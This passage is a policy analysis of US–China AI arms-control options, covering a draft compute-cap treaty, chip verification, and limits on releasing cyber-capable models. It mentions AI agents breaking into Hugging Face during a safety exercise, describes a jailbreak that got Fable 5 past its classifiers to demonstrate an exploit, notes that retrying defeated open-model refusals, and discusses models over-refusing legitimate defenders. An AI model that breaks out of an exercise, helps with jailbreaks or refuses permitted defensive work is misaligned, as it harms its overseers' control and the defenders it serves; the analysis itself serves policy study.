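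Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had stated more narrowly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

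Both countries have good reason to want this. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026 a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between them during an American operation against Iran. A commander who checks such a report before acting may prevent a disaster but may also lose time, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If one side secretly let machines decide, the other might be too slow, and an inspector could not easily tell from the weapons which side had cheated.

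The agreement as Bessent described it avoids most of this difficulty because it requires so little. Political leaders already expect to decide whether to begin a major operation. It is much less clear whether a commander who approves an operation must also approve each strike within it, and speed matters most in those individual strikes. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported in late November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. The two presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

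Bowie's prediction has held up well so far. The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of decisions that their leaders already wanted to make themselves. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

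## Judging a limit on AI training

A cap on training compute would require far more of the United States and China than the talks and warnings they have agreed to. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Companies have made their models more capable largely by using more compute, so a cap would slow progress on the most advanced models.

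Advocates have been writing treaties of this kind since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a moratorium that borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafting fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop anyone building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which may take decades. They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, but their draft is specific enough to judge by Bowie's questions.

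### What the draft allows and forbids

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first see all the training code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but their owners could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training.

This is a low ceiling. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would therefore go further than freezing the frontier, because companies could keep their best models but could not train new ones on the same scale.

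The draft enforces the ceiling by controlling chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

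The draft also bans some research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. A council would run the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and each could veto the council's decisions. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

### Which danger the cap is for

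A cap might reduce the danger of losing control of an AI system, of a rival's sudden breakthrough, or of criminals and terrorists misusing a model, but it does not help equally with all three.

Scher and colleagues worry most about loss of control, and a cap on training compute makes most sense for that risk because people can't lose control of a system that was never trained. They would rather limit models' abilities directly, but no one can reliably predict those before training, so the cap uses compute as a measurable substitute. The cap would do little about models already in use, such as those behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

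A cap's effect on the risk of surprise depends on inspection. If Chinese officials can see that American data centres are only serving customers, they have less reason to fear a breakthrough or to sabotage one. Without good inspection, a cap could make surprise more likely. In an open race, each government learns roughly how advanced the other is from the models its companies sell, but a secret project sells no models, so the first sign of it might be the finished system.

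Preventing misuse is the weakest reason for this cap. Developers have already published the weights of many models larger than 10²⁴ FLOP, and no treaty can recall them. A cap would keep more capable successors out of criminals' hands, but a rule against publishing their weights would do the same with much less sacrifice.

The purpose of a limit also affects where the ceiling should be. A government that mainly fears surprise could set it at the size of today's largest training runs, but one that fears loss of control needs a ceiling safely below the dangerous level, and nobody knows where that level is.

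### How far ahead is the United States?

The baseline is a race that American companies lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at six and a half months, based on how long ago American models scored about as well across dozens of tests as China's best models do now. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a range of three to nine months, with the research group Epoch AI at six to seven. Trump has claimed at least a year. But Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at just 3% in early October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

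The 3% is the difference between two scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Strong models tend to score close together near the top of a test, so 2.3 points might represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year. The figure also comes from a single test, and only three of the top 15 models on it were Chinese. The estimates in months are more useful here, but they still vary with the choice of tests, and comparing models on the market leaves out any that companies haven't released.

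They also don't measure quite what an official needs to know, because China's position depends partly on American work. Chinese companies can train on the answers of American models (called distillation), use smuggled chips, or copy methods that American laboratories have already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to draw on, rather than six or seven. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States. They argue that policy should depend on what the gap would become if America slowed down.

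A cap's appeal to China also depends on whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. Ahmed thinks the gap may widen as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect, while Bloomberg's analyst sees it closing. A Chinese official who agreed with Ahmed might welcome a cap because it would stop the Americans from pulling away, but one who agreed with the analyst would think a cap fixed China in second place just as it was about to catch up. The two governments could agree most easily if each were pessimistic about its own prospects, as Hughes and Katō Tomosaburō were in 1922.

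Equal ceilings on training would leave the United States ahead. It has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and could use it to run far more copies of better existing models. China would probably want something in return, as Japan did when it got the ban on Pacific bases. One possibility is access to more American chips for running models in monitored buildings.

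### What a secret project would do to the lead

Bowie's second question is what happens if someone cheats. Let *L* be the American lead in months when the cap begins. The United States stops improving its models. China pretends to stop but secretly carries on at a fraction *c* of the normal speed, where 1 is the pace at which American models were improving before. After *T* months, the lead is

*L* − *cT*.

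The table shows the speed, *c*, at which a secret project would just catch up. With a lead of 7 months and a cap that has lasted 12, the lead is gone if *c* is above 7/12, or 0.58. If the lead was actually only 3 months, the threshold is 0.25.

| American lead at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 7 months | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
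| 9 months | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Whether the lead is 3 months or 9 matters a great deal under a one-year cap but much less under a five-year cap. In five years, even a cheater's project running at a fifth of normal speed would erase a one-year lead. A long cap therefore has to depend on catching cheaters.

The formula assumes that nobody notices the project, that its speed stays constant, and that the honest side makes no progress. If the honest side still improves its models at a fraction *a* of normal speed, by finding better methods within the ceiling, the lead is *L* − (*c* − *a*)*T*. With *a* at 0.3, a 7-month lead lasts through the first year unless *c* is above 0.88. The research ban in the Scher draft would push *a* towards zero for anyone who obeyed it. The ban would therefore make cheating more damaging, but it would also keep the ceiling effective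 for longer.

Nobody knows what *c* would be, but ChinaTalk's estimate allows a rough guess. If following the Americans has saved China about seven months over two years, China alone would have moved at 17/24, or about 0.7, of the American pace. If the saving took three years to build up, the figure is about 0.8. Those speeds are for a whole country working openly, and a hidden project would have fewer chips and people. But its speed would fall by a smaller proportion than its compute, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before.

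A constant *c* is also unrealistic, because a secret project could learn from American models only until it matched them. So a cheater would probably find it easier to catch up with the United States than to pull ahead.

The same calculation is worse for China. If the United States cheats, China has no lead to use up, and the gap grows to *L* + *cT*. An American project running at half speed would widen a 7-month gap to 13 months within a year. China would therefore have good reason to demand stricter inspection than the United States needs, which is awkward because China has usually been the more secretive of the two.

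Detection limits the damage. If the United States discovers the project after *D* months, and its companies then need *R* months to get back to full speed, it keeps some lead as long as

*c*(*D* + *R*) < *L*.

This is the earlier condition for safety from breakout, with *L*/*c* as the time the cheater needs. If the cheater's project runs at half speed and companies need four months to restart, inspectors have ten months to find the project when the lead is seven months, but only two when the lead is three. American officials who believe the low estimates of the lead should therefore insist on much better inspection or refuse the cap.

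### What inspectors could find

Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. At 700 watts each, 10,000 chips draw 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect waste heat, substations and transmission lines. A government might hide the chips in an aluminium smelter, which already has a huge power supply, so inspectors would have to visit smelters too.

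Agencies might miss 1,000 chips, and whether that matters depends on what the chips could do. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Going past it would break the treaty, but a run of about that size would produce nothing that was new even in 2025. A run a hundred times larger would take 1,000 chips more than three years, 10,000 chips about four months, and 100,000 chips 12 days. The worrying size is around 10,000 chips, which is big enough to be useful and about as small as agencies can expect to find.

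China may already have the chips for it. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Even at the low end of that range, if Chinese officials declared 90% of the smuggled chips, 10,000 would remain undeclared.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Each method of checking exposes something else.

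| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | What else the other side learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Where the big data centres are | In use now | Little that it could not find out anyway |
| Sales records | Who bought chips | Available, but misses smuggled chips | Customers, possibly including secret government ones |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips there are and whether they are switched on | Could start quickly | Layout and security of the building |
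| Slow cables between chips | That the chips can run a model but not easily train one | Works with the training methods of 2025 | Very little |
| Reading code and repeating declared work | Whether a run is what its owner claims | Research at an early stage | Code, data and methods |
| Chips that report their own use | How much computing each chip has done | Two to five years away | Depends on the design |

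Chips that automatically report their own use would be the most convenient. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed that AI hardware should send its totals directly to an international agency, and that countries outside the agreement should face export controls. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how to build such chips. A small extra processor, sealed in with the AI chip, would record what the chip does or block it from breaking a rule, and would shut the device down if anyone tampered with it.

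Rivals would find it hard to trust the processor, because whoever designs it could leave a hidden weakness in it. People have suspected the American National Security Agency of doing this to two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. If one set of security parts added 5% to the cost of a chip, two might add 10%, which rivals could probably accept.

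Inspectors would also take apart finished devices chosen at random. If they test one device in a thousand, they have a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100 doctored devices and a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000, and they are almost certain to catch a batch of 10,000. The method suits a cap on training because a forbidden run takes thousands of chips. It would be a poor defence against a thief who wanted to copy a finished model, since the thief might need only one doctored device.

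None of this was ready when Scher and colleagues wrote. The figure of two to five years comes from a 2024 study, and Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the year after it. Any cap that began soon would therefore have to rely on people on site.

Coe and Vaynman argued that inspections fail when they expose a country to attack, and a compute cap clearly has that problem. To comply, a government would gather its chips into a limited number of places and tell its rival where they are. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that such sites are easier to disable, but a Chinese general might disagree. But satellites already show where the largest data centres are, so a government would mostly be revealing the location of the smaller ones. The draft also lets military sites use more automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners.

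The rules for surprise inspections have a more serious flaw. A government can ask to visit a suspected site within 24 hours, but the council has to approve by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could block a visit to its own secret project. The Soviet Union had a similar power over complaints about germ weapons. The other side would at least learn something from a refusal, and American officials could treat it as grounds to resume training, an open and reversible response of the kind Bowie preferred to a verdict. The draft would be better if it made explicit that a refusal could be treated this way.

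### A weaker bargain

In an earlier stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, the two governments would warn each other before any training run or release above an agreed size, but neither would have to stop anything. Once a year, each would also tell the other in confidence what its most important systems are for, what they can do, and where its data centres are.

Advance notice of large training runs would go beyond the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, which is for incidents that have already happened. It would reduce surprise, because if Chinese officials knew in March that an American company would begin a very large run in June, they would be less likely to mistake it for a secret military project. Both sides would keep training, so the American lead would not depend on whether China told the truth. If China hid a run, the United States would be about as well off as without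 the agreement, provided that its intelligence agencies had kept looking for hidden runs.

Giving notice of a training run carries some risk, because the date and address would help anyone planning sabotage. More importantly, notice does not directly reduce the risk of loss of control, since a government can give accurate notice of a reckless run. It might help indirectly, because the other government could object or share what it had learned from a similar system.

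For now, mutual warning is the better agreement for an American official who mainly fears being surprised or who thinks the lead is only three months. It is not enough for an official who sees a serious chance of losing control of the next generation of models. But even that official has a reason to start with it, because each government would learn how honestly the other reports before relying heavily on those reports.

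### How a cap could weaken a country that keeps it

A signatory could also lose even if nobody breaks the rules, because a fixed ceiling on computing permits better models each year. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling would in two years match a run that uses nine times as much computing today, and in five years one that uses 243 times as much. By then, sixteen unmonitored chips could do in three days what takes them two years now. Countries far behind would catch up, and small groups could train models that only a big company can train today.

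That estimate comes from a period when companies had more chips every year to test ideas on. Under a cap, progress would probably be slower. Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on that, so they would ban the research. They would also let the head of the agreement's technical body lower the ceiling immediately, for up to 30 days, while the council decided whether to keep the change.

The ban would be the hardest part of the draft to check, because a big training run needs a building full of chips, while a better algorithm may need only a few clever people and some ordinary computers. The draft relies on interviews, informers and tracking where researchers work. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff in total, so governments could keep track of many of the most important researchers. Still, Dodge and Hochberg's complaint about unequal enforcement is strongest here.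 An American who heard about a secret project could go to a newspaper, but a Chinese engineer would take a much bigger risk by doing the same, and an offer of asylum would help only those who managed to leave China.

Chips would also accumulate, because the draft lets factories keep producing them so that people can go on using existing models. If the world's stock doubled every year, it would be 32 times larger after five years. When the cap ended, companies could jump to training runs far bigger than any they had tried, which would defeat the cap's purpose for anyone worried about loss of control. It would also favour the country with the better chip factories. Governments could raise the cap in small steps rather than remove it, and the draft allows the council to limit annual chip production, but limiting production would make ordinary AI services scarcer and more expensive.

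Other countries might not join. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up with them, probably within a couple of years. They propose cutting that country off from chips. This could work for some time because the industry is so concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. If it failed, the draft would permit an attack on the outsider's data centres. Members promise not to treat such an attack on one of them as a provocation, but a member may not keep that promise once it is attacked, and an outsider would not have made it. Enforcing the cap by force would therefore add a danger of war, which should be counted in Brennan's *R*.

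Finally, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, cost industry and investors money, and give up the American technological lead. But they argue that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. A rival that complies gives up the same military improvements, which makes the military loss smaller, though it may still be unequal. If the United States was counting on better AI to make up for China's larger number of ships, a cap would hurt it more.

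A country's ability to restart would also weaken over time. Engineers would find other work and investors would leave, so *R* would rise with each year of the cap. A country that could return to full speed in four months at the start of the cap might need a year by the end. With a 7-month lead and a rival at half speed, its inspectors would then have two months instead of ten. Governments could pay companies to keep teams together, but skilled people with idle chips would also make the other side nervous.

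Whether these drawbacks outweigh the benefit depends mostly on how likely we are to lose control of AI. An official who thinks this very unlikely has little reason to accept so many drawbacks. An official who puts the chance near 10%, which Scher and colleagues take as a common expert estimate, should accept most of them, because a lead in AI is worth very little if the country does not survive.

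### When and how to leave

A government deciding whether to sign also has to know how the agreement ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, reports on several earlier treaties, including the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. He found that none of them set out conditions that would show its goal had been met and end the treaty. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied party can leave.

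He calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition. A good one should track the real danger, leave governments some freedom, be easy to check and have worked before, and he ranks these criteria roughly in that order. The criteria can conflict. A fixed date is very easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much better, but experts disagree about how much would be enough. A period without AI accidents is a flawed condition because somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident, and a few years without accidents from weak models are little evidence that strong ones are safe.

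Finke proposes postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the relaxation conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This is sensible because people will know more in five years. But a government that wants to race again could simply refuse every proposal and buy chips until the agreement ends. It would have no such incentive to stall if the ceiling stayed in place, perhaps rising slowly, until the parties agreed on something else, though fewer governments would sign an agreement with that rule.

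Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He is thinking of a country outside the agreement that was well behind, then obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice as soon as it saw the building work could be free to train again by the time the outsider was ready. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had shorter notice periods. If there were no such outsider, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

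Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and the departing country would have to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips before it left. This would stop a country from using withdrawal to build superintelligence. It would also make withdrawal nearly useless to a government that believes its survival is at stake, which might well break the agreement openly instead.

Finke's reasoning covers the country that leaves, but the notice period also protects the one that stays. If China announces that it is leaving, American companies need time to restart before China is free to train. So the notice should be at least as long as the slower partner needs to restart, and no longer than an outsider needs to build. Four months meets both conditions only if companies can return to full speed in that time. They might manage that early in a cap, but probably not after several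 years. The two governments would then have to choose between a notice period too long to respond to an outsider in time and one too short for the slower partner to restart before the other is free to train.

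## Judging limits on the release and use of AI models

A limit on deployment restricts who may use a finished model and for what, while a cap on training stops a company from building the model. Under a deployment limit, the company keeps its model and can train the next one, so its country gives up much less of its capability lead than it would under a cap. The country can also usually impose the limit without an agreement with a rival. The limit may even protect the lead, because Chinese companies cannot train on the outputs of an American model they cannot access.

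Deployment limits do little about loss of control inside an AI company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a safety exercise, and a rule about customers would not have stopped them. An official should therefore judge most deployment limits by how much they hinder people who would misuse a model and how much they burden everyone else.

### A head start for defenders

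In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, on condition that they used the model for defence, and did not sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

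OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. It judged that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It planned to sell Astra widely but reserve the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

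Early access helps defenders because they and attackers are looking for the same flaws. If both get the model on the same day, an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has not yet fixed. A defender who starts months earlier will have fixed many of the flaws by the time the attacker looks.

The advantage lasts only until attackers can get an equally good model somewhere else. Let *a* be the harm from attacks that withholding a model prevents each month, *d* the monthly harm from leaving defenders without it, and *l* the number of months before attackers have an equivalent. Withholding the model for *m* months is worth

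*a* × min(*m*, *l*) − *dm*.

If *a* is 10, *d* is 4 and *l* is 7, the benefit peaks at 42 after seven months. It then falls by 4 every month, because attackers have caught up and only defenders still go without. If the limit lasts longer than 17½ months, it does more harm than good. Giving vetted defenders access lowers *d*, which is the main argument for a programme like Anthropic's over withholding the model from everyone.

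### How many months withholding buys

Attackers' most likely substitute is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can withdraw such a model or stop its users from removing the safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap between these models and the best closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

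If that gap applied to Mythos Preview and Astra, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 and would match Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Anthropic forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

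An early test by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, shows why one number is not enough to describe what a model can do. They tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July and due to become open-weight that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, which the best models managed about 20 times. It was well behind by these measures, but it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts.

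An attacker who can try many networks may be satisfied with one success in ten. If each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Real networks are harder, because the simulated one had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. But a bank worried about a criminal gang attacking hundreds of companies has less time to prepare than a government worried about one reliable attack on its best-protected systems. People can also narrow the gap without a new model. Lawfare points out that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models.

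### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. The next table shows the share of flaws still unfixed when attackers obtain an equivalent model, assuming that defenders know about every flaw from the first day and fix a constant share of the remaining ones each month.

| Share fixed each month | Attackers catch up after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
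|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| 15% | 52% | 32% | 20% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 3% |

If the repair rate doubles from 15% to 30%, fewer flaws remain after four months than would remain after seven months at the slower rate. Hiring people to write and test patches may therefore do more good than three extra months of secrecy.

Repairs were slow at first. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in such software, so the known patches covered about 2% of them. That share understates the progress, since some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it and many still had time left in the usual 90 days for patching. But some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

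AI can help with this part too. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for approved security teams. The company said the model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and written working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports from two technology news sites, adds that the owners had patched all of them. These are a company's claims about its own product, and Firefox and Linux have far more engineers than most open-source projects. But if other projects can use the model similarly, the repair rate could rise a good deal.

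Giving vetted users access to a model becomes riskier as their number grows. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its original 50. If each had a one in a thousand chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one breach would be 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need access, and at that scale a breach would be practically certain. A stolen account does less damage than stolen weights, because the company can close it. Still, a list of trusted users can work for only a few months, after which a company has to rely mostly on safeguards in and around the model.

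On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Mythos 5 for trusted defenders and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that could help an attacker. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety against users trying to trick them into allowing dangerous ones. The American government intervened three days after the release.

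### The export-control directive of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national, in or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users as they logged in, so it turned off both models for everyone.

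The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the order on 30 June, and the public regained access to the model the next day.

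The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the order probably rested on a 2018 law under which the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

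Judged by Bowie's first question, the order did very little for American security if Anthropic's tests were right, because an attacker without Fable 5 could get the same help from Kimi. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and thought them extremely strong, but outsiders cannot compare its account with the government's evidence.

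Officials also had to decide before anyone had done those tests. If they thought there was even a 5% chance that the trick exposed the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, a pause of two or three days was a reasonable precaution. An 18-day suspension is harder to defend, at least without published evidence. The order was also badly targeted, since it covered a British engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. Export-control law deals with foreigners, and the government seems to have used it because it was the law available.

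The people who lost access to Mythos 5 were among those with the best claim to it. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* describes its users as selected security teams, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use it again, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for more partners, including those abroad. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so foreign defenders could still use those, but delaying allies' access can also hurt Americans. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Finding and fixing that flaw in any country would have helped protect American users.

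Some ordinary customers had built Fable 5 into their own software, often in systems that switch automatically to the newest model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every program that might be sending requests to Fable 5. Even after the models returned, the new classifier interrupted harmless coding work more often than the old one had.

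Anthropic has since proposed scoring each such trick, known as a jailbreak, on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. The June jailbreak would have scored very low on the first point, which is the comparison with the baseline. An agreed scale would let officials act quickly on a serious jailbreak without shutting down a product over a trivial one, provided someone other than the company does the scoring.

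### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

A government can also limit what its own armed forces do with AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The White House (2024). China's official summary included the same point. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the agreement was not prompted by fear that either country was about to hand the decision to a machine.

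The limit has little downside because a machine's main advantage here is speed. A few minutes matter to a government that expects to lose its missiles in their silos, but one with submarines at sea can wait, so it has no need to automate the decision.

Waiting for a person to review a warning also prevents accidents. Suppose a warning system mistakenly reports an attack once every ten years on average, and the reviewer recognises the mistake 19 times out of 20. A system that retaliated automatically would start a war after about ten years on average. Human review would increase that average to about 200 years.

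The promise would be hard to verify. An inspector would have to learn who can order a launch, how the order travels and what happens if the leader is dead, and no nuclear power will show a rival that. This is an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which proof of compliance helps an attacker. The software can also be changed the day after an inspection. And a government could technically keep the promise but defeat its purpose by giving an officer only three minutes to approve whatever the computer recommends.

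Neither side takes much risk by accepting the promise unverified. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, Americans would be in greater danger of an accidental war, but they would face that danger without the agreement too, and the American deterrent would be as strong as before. Nixon could sign the germ-weapons treaty without inspectors for a similar reason. The agreement's benefit is also modest, because the two governments promised only what they already intended. The benefit may grow if faster missiles or more vulnerable submarines later make automating launch decisions tempting to one of them.

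### Which military limits tend to hold

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looks for patterns in past attempts to restrict weapons. Scharre and Lamberth argue that success depends on how desirable and how feasible a limit is. Its desirability depends on how useful the weapon is to armies and how horrible people think it is. A limit is more feasible if the line between permitted and forbidden conduct is clear, states can tell whether others are complying, and only a few states have to take part. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is out of reach but narrower limits could work.

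Human control of nuclear launches does well on most of these factors, because armies lose little by it, almost everyone is horrified by the alternative, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But it is hard to verify. A rule that a person must approve each drone strike has much poorer prospects. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so an army that insists on approval may find its drones useless while the enemy's are still flying. Dozens of countries can build drones, and from the outside an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. The understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026 on major military operations falls somewhere between these two cases.

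A treaty against releasing models that are good at hacking would be weaker still. Governments value such models for spying as well as defence, and few people find a software exploit as abhorrent as poison gas. Attack and defence are also hard to tell apart, since the same request to find a flaw can come from an attacker or from the engineer who will fix it. The release of an open-weight model is at least easy to detect, because anyone can download it. But a single company in a country outside the treaty could defeat the treaty's purpose by releasing one.

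These factors can't simply be added up. A limit that requires a great military sacrifice may fail even with perfect verification, while an unverifiable limit that gives up little may survive. When judging a limit by what it contributes to national strategy, the military sacrifice probably deserves the most attention, because a government that gives up something it badly wants has a reason to cheat, and poor verification is dangerous only when such a reason exists.

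### When a limit leaves a country weaker

A limit on a cyber-capable model backfires if it slows defenders more than attackers. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders found that leading models often refused their requests. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more of this friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. Some researchers complained in November that limits on OpenAI's main programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

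They have a point, because the open models' refusals are almost no obstacle. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Astra is far stricter. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, up from 59% for OpenAI's previous leading model. Even so, if each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI's monitoring would catch some attackers first. Meanwhile, an honest defender who does not try to trick the model is simply refused.

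Vetting therefore has to be quick. If open-weight models are four months behind and a water company waits three months for approval, the water company has one month to find and repair its flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. An AI company that expects to keep defenders waiting longer than the lag should speed up its approvals or loosen the safeguards.

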